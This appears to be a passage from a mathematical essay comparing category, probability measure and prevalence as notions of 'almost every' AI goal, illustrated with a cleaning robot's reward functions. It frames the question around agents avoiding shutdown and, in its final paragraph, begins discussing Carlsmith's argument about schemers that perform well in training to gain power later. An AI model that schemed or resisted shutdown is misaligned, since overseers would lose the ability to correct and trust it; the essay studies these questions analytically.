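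Oxtoby notes that the result still holds if the players take turns adding blocks of decimal digits, of any finite length, to a number. The second player can then force a Liouville number. If the number has $N$ digits before the second player's $n$-th turn, that player adds $nN$ zeros and then a 1. The first $N$ digits form a fraction with denominator $q = 10^N$, and the final number differs from it by less than $1/q^n$. The growing runs of zeros, each followed by a 1, also make the number irrational. If the number has nine digits before the second player's second turn, that player adds 18 zeros, whereas 18 random digits would all be zero with probability $10^{-18}$.

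Topological genericity therefore describes what a player with unlimited fine control can force, whatever the other player does between turns. A random process isn't steered toward the set in this way, and that difference also bears on the philosopher Gordon Belot's use of comeager sets against Bayesian convergence theorems. The game is a fair model of how goals are chosen only if someone wants the reward function to end up in the comeager set and can keep refining it without limit, and a programmer who stops after finitely many decimal places doesn't have that control.

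Mathematicians have also studied versions of the game that restrict the players. Koul and Nandakumar (2026), in *Effective Banach-Mazur games & Poincaré Recurrence*, ask which sets the game characterizes when strategies must be computable. In a special case of a game that Wolfgang Schmidt introduced in 1966, every interval must be exactly half as long as the one before, so the second player can no longer add 18 zeros at once. A player can win this version even with some target sets that are both meager and null, according to the Tel Aviv University notes.

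## The case for a probability measure

The second player can steer the outcome of Mazur's game, but nobody steers a random draw, so forecasting its result requires a probability. In *The Theory of Probability*, Andrei Kolmogorov, who gave the field its modern axioms, explains that if lamps made under certain conditions burn for at least $T$ hours with probability $p$, then in long series of tests under those conditions, the share that last that long stays close to $p$. Expecting an agent with an unknown goal to avoid shutdown is likewise a claim about how often the goals that arise lead to that behavior.

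A probability measure can also give a set of reward functions an intermediate size, such as 1%, 50% or 99%, whereas topology classifies the set only as meager, comeager or neither. Topology cannot show, for example, whether the reward functions that send the cleaning robot to the dock form a larger set than those that keep it away.

### Kolmogorov's 1954 address

Kolmogorov took this position in his closing address to the 1954 International Congress of Mathematicians, published in French as *Théorie générale des systèmes dynamiques de la mécanique classique* (1958). He wanted to know which behaviors of mechanical systems are typical when the functions that define the system are arbitrary. Fascitiello (2025) quotes the passage in English in *For the Unity of Mathematics*. Kolmogorov found category interesting "rather as a means for proving existence" than as a way to solve actual problems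 in physics and mechanics. Measure seemed to him "quite reasonable and natural" from the standpoint of physics, and he credited John von Neumann with a forceful argument for it. But he saw an obstacle in "the absence of a natural measure in function spaces". The French version makes the same points but uses "exceptional sets" instead of "category".

The obstacle does not affect the initial states of a single system, which form a finite-dimensional space, because mechanics supplies a measure on that space that the motion preserves. According to *Nineteen Fifty-four* (Chierchia and Fascitiello, 2024), the center of Kolmogorov's program was in some sense a theorem about this measure. The theorem, which topological genericity cannot express, states that when a small disturbance affects certain solvable systems, regular motion survives on all but a small part of the space of states, and that this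 part shrinks to nothing as the disturbance does.

Like an initial state, a reward function with finitely many entries is a point in a finite-dimensional space. A reward curve resembles the functions for which Kolmogorov had no natural measure.

### What survives a change of distribution

Suppose two people disagree about the distribution of the robot's three rewards, but both use a density that is positive everywhere. They still agree about which sets of reward functions have probability zero. A set with zero volume has probability zero under any density. A set with positive volume has positive probability under both of their densities. For either density, the parts of the set where the density exceeds $1, \tfrac12, \tfrac13$ and so on cover the whole set, because the density is positive everywhere, so at least one part has positive volume. If that part has volume $v$ and the density there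 exceeds $1/n$, the set has probability at least $v/n$.

Two measures with the same null sets are *equivalent*. Eldredge (2016), in *Analysis and Probability on Infinite-Dimensional Spaces*, compares them to a fair die and a loaded die that shows 6 half the time. Many sixes are evidence for the loaded die, but no sequence of rolls rules out the fair one. If one die always shows an even number and the other always shows an odd number, a single roll identifies the die. These two distributions are *mutually singular*, meaning that some set has probability 1 under one and 0 under the other.

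A smooth change of coordinates with a smooth inverse preserves null sets because, within a bounded region, it stretches distances by at most a fixed factor. If small cubes with total volume $\varepsilon$ cover a set, then cubes with total volume at most a fixed multiple of $\varepsilon$ cover its image. So a claim about almost every positive reward doesn't depend on whether one records the reward or its logarithm.

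The volume of a set of rewards depends on the scale used to measure reward. If a reward $r$ is uniform on $[0,1]$, it exceeds $\tfrac12$ with probability $\tfrac12$. If $r^2$ is uniform instead, the probability is $\tfrac34$, because $r > \tfrac12$ exactly when $r^2 > \tfrac14$. A rule that assigns equal probability to equal volumes doesn't determine which scale to use.

If a set and its complement both have positive volume, some positive density gives the set any chosen probability $p$ strictly between 0 and 1, by spreading $p$ over the set and $1-p$ over the complement. The reward functions that keep the robot away from the dock can therefore go from a majority to an arbitrarily small minority when the density changes.

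Additional assumptions can fix some of these numbers. The dock's one-in-three chance of having the highest reward doesn't require uniform rewards. It holds whenever the three rewards are independent and have the same continuous distribution, because the rooms are then interchangeable and only the ranking matters. Gambles are different. Suppose the robot must choose between the kitchen and an action that leads to the office or the dock with equal probability. It prefers the kitchen when $k > (o+d)/2$. If the rewards are uniform, this has probability $\tfrac12$ by symmetry. If their squares are uniform, a reward is at most $t$ with probability $t^2$, and the probability becomes

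$$1 - \frac{E[(o+d)^2]}{4} = 1 - \frac{1}{4}\left(\frac12 + \frac12 + 2\cdot\frac23\cdot\frac23\right) = \frac{19}{36} \approx 0.53.$$

### No uniform measure on reward curves

In finite dimensions, volume gives "almost every" a meaning without a choice of probability distribution. Volume is translation-invariant, so shifting a set doesn't change its size, but no useful measure on a space of curves has this property.

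On a separable infinite-dimensional Banach space, a translation-invariant measure either is zero or gives every nonempty open set infinite measure. A Banach space is a vector space with a notion of length under which it is complete, and it is separable if it has a countable dense subset. The continuous reward curves under the largest-gap distance form a separable infinite-dimensional Banach space.

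To prove this, suppose that some nonempty open set has finite measure. It contains a ball of radius $r$, which also has finite measure. As shown below, that ball contains infinitely many disjoint balls of radius $r/8$. These are shifted copies of one another, so they all have the same measure. Their measures have a finite sum, so each must be zero. Because the space is separable, countably many such balls cover it, so the whole space has measure zero.

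For reward curves, the small balls can be centered on tent-shaped functions of height $r/2$. The first tent lies between 10 and 20 degrees, the next between 20 and 25, the next between 25 and 27.5, and so on. Any two tents differ by $r/2$ at either peak, so the balls of radius $r/8$ around them are disjoint. These balls all lie inside the ball of radius $r$ around the zero curve, and shifting them gives the same arrangement inside any other ball of that radius.

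For other Banach spaces, Eldredge uses Riesz's lemma. For any finite-dimensional subspace, the lemma guarantees a point of length at most 1 that is more than $\tfrac12$ away from the subspace. Applying the lemma repeatedly, each time to the subspace spanned by the points already chosen, produces an infinite sequence of points more than $\tfrac12$ from one another. Multiplying these points by $r/2$ gives the centers of the small balls.

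The result is less surprising given how quickly volume grows with radius in high dimensions. Doubling the radius of a ball in $n$ dimensions multiplies its volume by $2^n$, a factor of 1024 in ten dimensions and about $10^{30}$ in a hundred.

Weaker requirements don't help much. *A convenient setting for infinite-dimensional analysis* (2024) reaches the same conclusion from the assumption that balls of equal radius have equal measure. One could also let shifts change a set's measure and require only that null sets stay null. Hunt and colleagues note that no nonzero measure on these spaces satisfies even this condition if countably many sets of finite measure cover the space. Nicolay's *Prevalence Theory* gives a recent statement of the result for separable Banach spaces.

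Every probability measure meets that covering condition. So for any probability distribution over reward curves, there is a set of curves with probability zero that has positive probability after some bonus curve is added to every curve in it. In finite dimensions, this cannot happen if the distribution has an everywhere positive density. *Topics of Measure Theory on Infinite Dimensional Spaces* (2023) notes that some measures are invariant under a restricted set of shifts, so not every bonus need have this effect.

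### Why Gaussian measures do not fill the gap

A Gaussian measure on a space of curves is a distribution under which every continuous linear measurement of the curve, such as its value at a point or its average, has a normal distribution. The best-known example comes from Brownian motion. With the temperature range of 10 to 30 degrees rescaled to $[0, 1]$, a Brownian reward curve $f$ with volatility $\sigma$ is continuous, has $f(0) = 0$, and changes independently over non-overlapping intervals. Its change over an interval of length $\ell$ is normal with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2\ell$. When $\sigma = 1$, the distribution of these curves is called Wiener measure.

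Now divide the range into $2^n$ equal parts and add up the squared changes:

$$S_n = \sum_{k=1}^{2^n} \left(f\!\left(\frac{k}{2^n}\right) - f\!\left(\frac{k-1}{2^n}\right)\right)^2.$$

The limit of $S_n$ as $n$ grows, if it exists, is the *quadratic variation* of the curve. Each squared change has mean $\sigma^2/2^n$, so $S_n$ has mean $\sigma^2$. Its variance is $2\sigma^4/2^n$. By Chebyshev's inequality, $S_n$ differs from $\sigma^2$ by more than $\delta$ with probability at most $2\sigma^4/(2^n\delta^2)$. The sum of these bounds over $n$ is finite, so with probability 1, for every $\delta > 0$, $S_n$ differs from $\sigma^2$ by more than $\delta$ for only finitely many $n$. The quadratic variation is therefore $\sigma^2$ with probability 1.

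So almost every curve has quadratic variation 1 if the volatility is 1, and quadratic variation 4 if the volatility is 2. Having quadratic variation 1 therefore has probability 1 under the first distribution and probability 0 under the second. The difference is clear well before the limit: with 1024 parts, $S_n$ has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.04 in the first case, and mean 4 and standard deviation 0.18 in the second.

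Paul Lévy proved a stronger version of this convergence. In *Scale-Invariant Measurability in Wiener Space*, Johnson and Skoug (1979) use it to split the curves into disjoint sets, one for each value of the quadratic variation and one for curves whose quadratic variation doesn't exist. The distribution for each positive volatility assigns probability 1 to its own set. They also give a short proof of Cameron and Martin's result that, for any function of volatility with values between 0 and 1, some property of curves has the probability given by that function at every volatility. For example, a property could have probability 1 at volatility 1, probability 0 at volatility 1.001 and probability 0.37 at volatility 2.

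However, the choice between volatilities 1 and 2 does not affect an agent's behavior, because doubling every reward turns one distribution into the other and leaves every optimal policy optimal. A better test compares constant volatility with a volatility of 1 below 20 degrees and 2 above. With probability 1, the quadratic variation over the upper half of the range equals that over the lower half under constant volatility, but is four times as large when the volatility changes. Multiplying all rewards by a positive constant does not change this ratio, so the two distributions are mutually singular even if one ignores the scale of the rewards.

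Suppose the robot can set the room to whichever temperature has the highest reward. Under constant volatility, that temperature is above 20 degrees with probability $\tfrac12$. Under the second distribution, the probability is $\tfrac{2}{\pi}\arctan 2 \approx 0.70$. The highest reward in each half of the range exceeds the reward at 20 degrees by an amount distributed like the absolute value of a normal variable, and doubling the volatility above 20 degrees doubles that amount in the upper half. Each distribution gives probability 1 to a fine roughness that has probability 0 under the other, but for this choice of temperature they merely give different probabilities, as two densities might in finite dimensions. Mutual singularity is therefore most damaging to "almost every" claims about fine properties of a reward curve.

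Feldman (1958), in *Equivalence and Perpendicularity of Gaussian Processes*, proved that any two Gaussian measures on the same space are either equivalent or mutually singular. Jaroslav Hájek found this independently, and the result is now known as the Feldman–Hájek dichotomy. Small differences can decide which case holds. Consider an infinite list of outcomes with independent normal rewards of mean 0. Compare a distribution in which every standard deviation is 1 with another in which the $i$-th is $a_i > 0$. The two are equivalent exactly when

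$$\sum_{i=1}^{\infty} (a_i^2 - 1)^2 < \infty.$$

If $a_i = 1 + 1/i$, the terms shrink like $4/i^2$, so their sum is finite and the distributions are equivalent. If $a_i = 1 + 1/\sqrt{i}$, the terms shrink like $4/i$, so their sum is infinite and the distributions are mutually singular. In both cases the standard deviations approach 1, and the distributions of the first million rewards are equivalent. Multiplying every reward by 1.001 also produces a mutually singular distribution. *An Introduction to Stochastic PDEs* (2009) proves this for scaling an infinite-dimensional Gaussian measure by any constant other than 1 or $-1$.

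Shifting a Gaussian measure can also give positive probability to sets that had probability zero. *An introduction to Malliavin calculus* (2025) describes the shifts that avoid this, which in infinite dimensions form a set of probability zero themselves. For Brownian motion, they are the curves that start at zero and have a slope whose square has a finite integral. Many smooth bonuses that a designer might add therefore don't cause this problem, but adding a second, independently drawn Brownian curve almost surely does.

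### Naming the measure

Someone who thinks predictions need a probability can accept all these results and reply that a claim about reward curves must name and defend its measure. Hunt and colleagues agree that Wiener measure suits some problems, but they propose prevalence to avoid choosing one measure for the whole space.

In 1954, Kolmogorov proposed a way to identify exceptional events using ordinary volume instead of a measure on functions. He would describe the unknown function by finitely many numbers that can take arbitrary values in some region, and neglect any event that can occur only when those numbers fall in a null set. For flows on the surface of a doughnut, he used the two average frequencies of rotation and neglected the cases in which their ratio is rational. But someone must still choose the numbers. If quadratic variation is one of them, having quadratic variation exactly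 1 counts as exceptional, although it is certain for Brownian curves with volatility 1.

A defense of a measure has to connect it to the process that produces the goals, just as the probability for lamps depends on how the factory makes them. Brownian motion would be a poor model of a designer who writes smooth formulas. If a curve's slope never exceeds $M$ in size, then $S_n$, the sum of its squared changes over $2^n$ equal steps of $[0,1]$, is at most $2^n(M/2^n)^2 = M^2/2^n$, so the curve's quadratic variation is zero. Brownian motion with any positive volatility therefore gives probability zero to the set of all curves with bounded slope, which contains every goal this designer would write.

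Defending a probability measure does not require knowing the exact distribution of goals. In finite dimensions, suppose the exceptional set occupies a thousandth of a cube of side 1, and the density of the actual distribution on that cube is nowhere above 10. The exceptions then have probability at most 1%. Using this bound requires evidence that training or design does not make goals more than ten times as dense in any part of the cube as they would be under a uniform distribution.

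## The case for prevalence

Although no measure on a space of reward curves is analogous to volume, "almost every" curve can still be defined by choosing a separate measure to test each exceptional set. J. P. R. Christensen introduced this idea in 1972, and many authors now call his negligible sets Haar null. Hunt and colleagues found the same idea independently twenty years later, calling the negligible sets *shy* and their complements *prevalent*. In a 1993 addendum, they acknowledged Christensen's earlier work and noted that the two definitions are equivalent in spaces with a countable dense subset.

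### Replacing volume with noise

In finite dimensions, one can recognize a null set without measuring its volume. Take a set $S$ of the cleaning robot's reward triples $(k, o, d)$ and a random triple $X$, which serves as noise. Suppose that from every starting triple $y$, the sum $y + X$ lands in $S$ with probability zero. Then $S$ has volume zero, because

$$0 = \int P(y + X \in S)\,dy = E\big[\text{volume of } S - X\big] = \text{volume of } S.$$

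The middle step changes the order of integration. For a fixed value of the noise, the starting triples that end up in $S$ form a shifted copy of $S$, which has the same volume as $S$. Conversely, if $S$ is null, noise drawn uniformly from a ball passes the test.

This test needs only shifts and a probability distribution for the noise, and both exist in infinite dimensions. The definition uses two technical terms. A *Borel set* is one that can be built from open sets by taking complements and countable unions. A set is *compact* if every sequence in it has a subsequence that converges to a point of the set. A Borel set $S$ is shy if there is a probability measure $\mu$, with all its probability on some compact set, such that

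$$\mu(S + v) = 0 \quad\text{for every } v.$$

Any other set is shy if it lies inside a shy Borel set. The measure may depend on $S$, but the same measure has to work for every shift $v$. For goals, this means we can choose the noise distribution to suit the exceptional set, but the same distribution has to work for every reward function we add the noise to.

The definition fails without the Borel condition. Elekes and Steprāns (2012), in *Haar null sets and the consistent reflection of non-meagreness*, constructed a set of real numbers that is not null, even though every shifted copy of it meets a certain thin Cantor set in at most one point. If noise is spread over that Cantor set so that no single value has positive probability, it therefore lands in any given shifted copy with probability zero.

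### Probes

The noise can often be a random multiple of a single curve $w$. A Borel set $S$ of reward curves is shy if, for every curve $R$, the numbers $t$ for which $R + tw$ belongs to $S$ have total length zero. The line of multiples of $w$ is then called a *probe*. Hunt and colleagues also use probes with several dimensions, which add random multiples of several curves.

For example, consider the reward curves on $[0,1]$ whose integral, and hence average reward, is zero. Adding a constant $c$ to a curve $R$ gives

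$$\int_0^1 (R(x) + c)\,dx = \int_0^1 R(x)\,dx + c,$$

which is zero for exactly one value of $c$. A single number has length zero, so the constant curves are a probe and the curves with zero integral are shy. If $c$ is uniform on $[0,1]$, the new curve has zero integral with probability zero, whatever the original curve was.

### What prevalence keeps

Subsets and shifted copies of shy sets are shy, and in finite dimensions the shy sets are exactly the null sets.

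Prevalent sets are also dense, because the noise can be made arbitrarily small. Finitely many small balls cover the compact set that supports the noise, so at least one ball has positive probability. The noise remains a valid test for prevalence when it is restricted to that ball and shifted to the origin. A suitable random change of arbitrarily small size therefore produces a prevalent property with probability 1.

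Countable unions of shy sets are shy. If the noise $X$ works for a set $S$, then so does $X + Y$ for any independent noise $Y$, because $X$ works from every starting curve, including $R + Y$. For a sequence of shy sets $S_1, S_2, \dots$, choose independent noises $X_1, X_2, \dots$ that work for the corresponding sets, with $X_n$ no larger than $2^{-n}$. Their sum converges because the space is complete, and it works for every $S_n$. Countably many prevalent properties therefore hold together on a prevalent set, and a property and its negation cannot both be prevalent.

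### Almost every reward curve has one best outcome

Suppose the robot can choose any outcome $x$ in $[0,1]$ and receives reward $R(x)$, where $R$ is continuous. Adding a constant cannot break a tie for the best outcome, since it raises every reward equally. The constant curves are therefore useless as a probe here, but the tilt $w(x) = x$ works. Let

$$M(t) = \max_x\,[R(x) + tx].$$

For each fixed $x$, the expression in brackets is a line in $t$ with slope $x$. The function $M$ is the upper envelope of these lines, so it is convex. If $x$ is a best outcome at some $t$, its line touches $M$ there and lies on or below $M$ everywhere else. If two outcomes are both best at the same $t$, two lines with different slopes touch $M$ there, so $M$ has a kink at that $t$.

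A convex function has at most countably many kinks. Its slope never decreases, and at each kink it jumps over an interval of values. These intervals do not overlap, so each contains a different rational number. For any $R$, therefore, at most countably many values of $t$ produce a tie, so these values have total length zero.

For example, $R(x) = \cos 4\pi x$ reaches its maximum of 1 at $x = 0$, $\tfrac12$ and $1$. Then $M(t) = 1$ for $t \le 0$ and $M(t) = 1 + t$ for $t \ge 0$, so the only kink is at $t = 0$. The unique best outcome is $x = 1$ under any upward tilt and $x = 0$ under any downward tilt.

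For other curves, the bad tilts can be dense. Let $q_1, q_2, \dots$ be the rational numbers between $-1$ and $1$, and let $M$ be a convex function whose slope rises from 0 to 1 by jumping $2^{-i}$ at each $q_i$. Then $R(x) = \min_t\,[M(t) - tx]$ is a continuous reward curve, and every rational tilt between $-1$ and $1$ produces a tie. A random tilt still avoids them all with probability 1.

Uniqueness is topologically generic too. For each $n$, the curves with two best outcomes at least $1/n$ apart form a closed set, because a limit of such curves also has two such outcomes. An arbitrarily small tilt can move any curve out of this set, so the set contains no ball and, being closed, is nowhere dense. The curves with ties are the union of these sets over all $n$, so they form a meager set. This union is also Borel, as the definition of shy requires.

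The result holds for much more general outcomes than points on a line. Morris (2020), in *Prevalent uniqueness in ergodic optimisation*, considered a system that moves through a compact space of states and proved that, for a prevalent set of reward functions, only one long-run pattern of motion has the highest average reward. If the system never moves, a pattern is a probability distribution over states, and the best patterns put all their probability on the states with the highest reward. The theorem then implies that almost every continuous reward function on a compact space has only one best outcome. The proof replaces the single tilt with a sequence of tilts that together distinguish any two patterns, and combines the resulting prevalent sets.

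*Typical Uniqueness in Ergodic Optimization* (Jenkinson, Li and colleagues, 2025) gave a shorter proof based on a theorem of Christensen's. Changing a reward function by at most $\varepsilon$ changes its highest attainable average by at most $\varepsilon$. Christensen proved that a function with such a bound is differentiable in every direction outside a shy set. A tie between two outcomes prevents differentiability, because raising the reward near one of them raises the maximum, but lowering it leaves the maximum unchanged.

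Jenkinson and colleagues' main result is stronger than both prevalence and topological genericity. They showed that countably many hypersurfaces cover the ties in any separable Banach space of continuous functions that is dense among all continuous functions. Each hypersurface is the graph of a difference of two convex functions and may be curved, unlike the three planes $k = o$, $k = d$ and $o = d$ that contain the robot's ties. *Ergodic Optimization with Linear Constraints* (2026) extends prevalent uniqueness to problems in which the patterns must also satisfy linear constraints.

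Ties can still be common in practice. A designer may give the same top reward to every temperature between 18 and 22 degrees, and noise that only raises or lowers all rewards by the same amount would not break that tie. A tie has probability zero if the process includes a random tilt that has a density and is independent of the rest of the curve. More generally, noise in a function space has to vary in a direction that matters for the exceptional set in question.

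Whether a property holds for almost every goal also depends on the goal space. Curves with a continuous slope form a shy set among continuous curves. If $w$ does not have a continuous slope, at most one $t$ gives $R + tw$ a continuous slope, because the difference of two such curves would be a nonzero multiple of $w$. A designer who writes only smooth formulas therefore stays inside a shy set, and a property of almost every continuous curve may fail for all of that designer's goals. Almost every smooth reward curve still has one best outcome, because the tilt $w(x) = x$ is itself smooth and the same probe applies.

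### Comparisons with topological genericity

The reward curves whose value at 20 degrees is a Liouville number are comeager but shy. Elekes and Nagy (2016), in *Haar null and Haar meager sets*, describe a general way to produce such examples. If a continuous linear map sends one space onto another, preimages of shy sets are shy and preimages of meager sets are meager. The split of the real line into a null set and a meager set therefore gives a split of a space of curves into a shy set and a meager set.

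The split can even concern preferences. Suppose $R(0) < R(\tfrac12) < R(1)$. An agent that maximizes expected reward is indifferent between outcome $\tfrac12$ and a gamble that gives outcome 1 with probability $p$ and outcome 0 otherwise when

$$p = \frac{R(\tfrac12) - R(0)}{R(1) - R(0)}.$$

Among the curves with this ranking, those for which $p$ is a Liouville number form a set that is topologically generic but shy. The rescalings that preserve preferences between gambles leave $p$ unchanged, so this disagreement between category and measure does not depend on the choice of scale. However, no experiment with finite precision could determine whether $p$ is a Liouville number.

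Prevalence and topological genericity also disagree without any special construction. One example is the reward of an outcome drawn uniformly from $[0,1]$. Balka, Elekes and colleagues (2020), in *Singularity of maps of several variables and a problem of Mycielski*, note that for a prevalent set of continuous curves, this random reward has a density, so it falls in any given null set with probability zero. For a topologically generic curve, some null set contains the random reward with probability 1.

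Permutations of an infinite list give another example. A topologically generic permutation has only finite cycles, with infinitely many of every length, because any finite part of a permutation can be completed so that all its cycles close. But Randall Dougherty and Jan Mycielski proved that a prevalent set of permutations have infinitely many infinite cycles and only finitely many finite ones. For permutations, a shift means composing with fixed permutations before and after. They choose each new value of a random permutation from such a wide range that it is rarely a number already used, so cycles seldom close.

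In other cases the two notions agree. Stefan Banach observed that the graph of a topologically generic homeomorphism of $[0,1]$ onto itself has length 2. Mycielski asked whether the same holds for a prevalent one, and Balka and colleagues proved that it does. The length cannot exceed 2, because the graph moves a total distance of 1 horizontally and 1 vertically. It equals 2 exactly when the slope is zero at almost every point, as with the scale $h$ built from a biased coin. An increasing homeomorphism is a change of reward scale that preserves rankings, so smooth changes of scale are exceptional under both notions.

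Homeomorphisms form a group under composition, not a vector space, but choosing a single measure for them is no easier. *Some aspects of topological dynamics of Polish groups* (2026) shows that if a complete separable group has a nontrivial measure whose null sets stay null under shifts, then the group is locally compact, meaning that every point has a compact neighborhood.

The agreement is less complete for homeomorphisms of a square or a higher-dimensional cube. In dimension $d \ge 2$, Balka and colleagues proved that the graph of a topologically generic homeomorphism has infinite $d$-dimensional size. For prevalence, they showed only that the set of homeomorphisms with this property is not shy. They also considered the homeomorphisms that, at almost every point, are differentiable with a derivative that flattens volume to zero. This set is meager but neither shy nor prevalent.

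Proving that a set is small in one sense, topological or measure-theoretic, can leave open whether it is small in the other. *The Set of Universal Interpolating Functions is Nowhere Dense* (2026) proves that a class of continuous functions is nowhere dense and asks whether the class is also shy. *Inhomogeneous Sobolev and Besov Spaces* (2025) determines how the smoothness of prevalent functions varies from point to point in some spaces. For related spaces where the answer is known for topologically generic functions, it conjectures the same answer for prevalent functions.

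### Limits of prevalence

Prevalence requires a way to shift one goal by another. Reward functions can be added, but the sum may fall outside the goal space. If rewards must lie between 0 and 1, for example, adding a bonus can push a reward above 1. Economists have developed a relative version of prevalence for convex sets of this kind. Hunt and colleagues point out that the theory is harder on curved spaces with no natural shifts. *The concept of null in general spaces and contexts* (2025) proposes a broader definition that separates the purely set-theoretic requirements for a null set from those that depend on the structure of the space.

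Even a continuous linear map can turn a shy set into one that is not shy. For example, in the space of infinite lists of rewards, with one reward for each outcome, the lists with zeros in every odd position form a shy set. But deleting the odd positions turns this set into the set of all possible lists. Whether a set of goals is negligible can therefore depend on how someone represents them.

Prevalence also lacks a full version of Fubini's theorem, which in finite dimensions makes it possible to find the size of a set by examining its slices. Elekes and Nagy give a counterexample with lists of integers, and it also works for real rewards. Consider pairs of lists $(s, t)$ such that

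$$0 \le s_n \le t_n \quad\text{for every } n.$$

We can think of $t_n$ as a cap on the reward $s_n$ for outcome $n$. For any fixed list of nonnegative caps $t$, the permitted lists $s$ are shy. Suppose we add two different multiples, $a$ and $b$, of the list $w_n = n(t_n + 1)$ to the same list, and both results are permitted. Then $|a - b|\,w_n$ is at most $t_n$, so $|a - b|$ is less than $1/n$ for every $n$, which is impossible because $a$ and $b$ are different.

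Yet the set of permitted pairs is not shy. In a compact set of pairs, the entries in each position are bounded, so we can raise every $s_n$ until none is negative, and then raise every $t_n$ above the largest possible $s_n$. This moves the whole compact set into the set of permitted pairs. Any noise supported on that compact set now lands among the permitted pairs with probability 1, so no noise passes the test.

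Christensen found a more extreme example, a set of pairs that each consist of a point in an infinite-dimensional space and an angle. For every point, almost every angle gives a pair in the set, but for every angle, almost no point does. If the points were goals and the angle were a setting in the environment, every goal would lead to the behavior in almost every setting, although in each setting almost no goal would. Elekes and Nagy describe a partial remedy. If one of the two spaces is finite-dimensional, a Borel set of pairs is shy exactly when almost all of its slices along that space are null. This makes Christensen's set prevalent.

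Being not shy is also weaker than having positive probability. Under any one probability distribution, at most $n$ disjoint sets can each have probability $1/n$ or more, so only countably many disjoint sets can have positive probability. But grouping the infinite lists of rewards by which outcomes have negative rewards gives uncountably many disjoint sets. None is shy, because any compact set of lists can be shifted to fit any pattern of negative rewards. Elekes and Nagy report a theorem of Sławomir Solecki that uncountable families like this exist in a large class of spaces, including the continuous reward curves. Showing that the goals leading to some behavior are not shy therefore does not show that any particular selection process ever produces them.

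Finally, prevalence cannot express "more than half". Hunt and colleagues tried to define intermediate sizes with a *lower density* and an *upper density*:

$$\rho^-(S) = \sup_\mu \inf_v \mu(S + v), \qquad \rho^+(S) = \inf_\mu \sup_v \mu(S + v),$$

where $\mu$ ranges over the probability measures carried by compact sets. If the two agree, their common value is the *relative prevalence* of $S$. It is 0 for shy sets and 1 for prevalent sets.

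The set of curves whose average reward rounds down to an even integer has relative prevalence $\tfrac12$, because adding a constant drawn uniformly from $[0,2]$ to any curve gives a curve in the set with probability $\tfrac12$. This works only because the set looks much the same after every shift. Every bounded set has relative prevalence 0, even the set of all reward curves with values between 0 and 1, which is not shy because it contains an open ball.

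Properties that affect behavior usually lack this regularity. Let $x \in [0,1]$ represent the temperatures from 10 to 30 degrees, and let $S$ be the set of reward curves whose best temperatures are all above 20 degrees. Whatever the noise, the curves in its compact set all have values between $-B$ and $B$ for some number $B$. Adding $cx$ with $c > 4B$ to these curves moves all their best temperatures above 20 degrees, and adding $-cx$ moves them all below 20 degrees. $S$ therefore has lower density 0 and upper density 1. A claim that most reward curves lead the robot to heat the room above 20 degrees still needs a probability measure, even though almost every curve has a single best temperature.

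## The case that none of these notions predicts which goals arise

A probability measure helps to predict the robot's room temperature only if it describes how the robot's goal came about. Sceptics make this objection to category, volume and prevalence. Any actual agent gets its goal through training, design or copying, and how often a behavior occurs depends on that process. Whether a set of goals is meager, null or shy is a fact about the goal space, and it would stay the same if developers changed their training methods. The sceptics accept that the true distribution of a process predicts its results, but they object to substituting another notion of size without an argument that links the two.

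### Every random process lands in a negligible set

A theorem supports the sceptics for infinite-dimensional goal spaces. For any probability measure $\mu$ on the Borel sets of a separable infinite-dimensional Banach space, such as the space of continuous reward curves under the largest-gap distance, some set $C$ with $\mu(C) = 1$ is both meager and shy.

The proof starts by constructing compact sets with probability close to 1. For each $k$, countably many closed balls of radius $1/k$ cover the space, so finitely many of them cover a set of probability at least $1 - \varepsilon/2^k$. Let $K$ be the set of points that these finite collections cover for every $k$. Then $K$ has probability at least $1 - \varepsilon$. It is closed, and finitely many balls of radius $1/k$ cover it for every $k$, so it is compact because the space is complete. Repeating this as $\varepsilon$ shrinks to 0, and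 taking the union of each compact set with the earlier ones, gives compact sets $K_1 \subset K_2 \subset \dots$ whose union $C$ has probability 1.

Every ball in the space contains an infinite sequence of points that are all at least some fixed distance apart, so no subsequence converges. A compact set therefore contains no ball. Each $K_n$ is closed and contains no ball, so it is nowhere dense, and $C$ is meager.

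To show that $C$ is shy, let $D_n$ be the set of all products $t(x - y)$ with $|t| \le n$ and $x, y$ in $K_n$. Each $D_n$ is compact too, so the union of the $D_n$ is meager and some curve $w$ lies outside it. If $R + sw$ and $R + tw$ both belonged to $C$ for different numbers $s$ and $t$, dividing their difference by $s - t$ would give $w$, so $w$ would lie in some $D_n$, a contradiction. For every curve $R$, then, at most one multiple of $w$ moves $R$ into $C$, so the multiples of $w$ are a probe.

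Brownian reward curves make this concrete. With probability 1, such a curve $f$ satisfies

$$|f(x) - f(y)| \le n\,|x - y|^{1/3} \quad\text{for all } x, y$$

for some $n$. For each $n$, the curves that start at zero and satisfy this bound form a compact set. The curve $w(x) = x^{1/4}$ works as a probe, because it breaks the bound for every $n$ by rising too fast near zero. Adding any nonzero multiple of it to a Brownian curve takes the curve out of $C$ with probability 1.

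The complement of $C$ is comeager and prevalent, but the process produces a goal in it with probability zero. So for every process, some property holds for almost all goals in both senses but has probability zero.

This does not make any particular generic property improbable, since $C$ depends on $\mu$. With probability 1, a Brownian reward curve has a single best temperature and no derivative anywhere, and both properties are also generic by category and prevalence. Hemmo and Shenker, in *Probability and Typicality in Deterministic Physics*, cite Norbert Wiener's result that Brownian paths are nowhere differentiable with probability 1. They add that explaining how real Brownian particles behave depends on assuming that the particles' actual paths belong to this probability-one set. One has to check each property against the process, and if it passes, the prediction does not need the genericity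 result.

Stinchcombe (2000), in *The gap between probability and prevalence: Loneliness in vector spaces*, states the part of the theorem about shy sets for infinite-dimensional complete metric vector spaces. He calls shyness the best available definition of "small" in these spaces, but he also proves that repeated sampling doesn't close the gap. Suppose someone draws points independently from one distribution, and the $n$-th draw counts as a hit if it lands within a distance $r_n$ of a fixed target, where $r_n$ shrinks to zero. If the draws are uniform on $[0,1]$ and $r_n = 1/n$, the chance of hitting a target inside the interval is eventually $2/n$. These chances have an infinite sum, so the draws hit the target infinitely often with probability 1. Stinchcombe shows that in a large class of infinite-dimensional spaces that includes the reward curves, only a shy set of targets is hit infinitely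 often, however slowly $r_n$ shrinks.

None of this applies directly to a neural network, because a distribution over its finitely many parameters can have a density. Sceptics object instead that nobody knows the density.

### Carlsmith's counting argument

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, examines how likely training is to produce a *schemer*, a model that performs well in training as a strategy for gaining power later, for itself or other AIs, because its goals extend beyond the training episode. The training method is stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which changes a network's parameters in many small steps that tend to improve its score.

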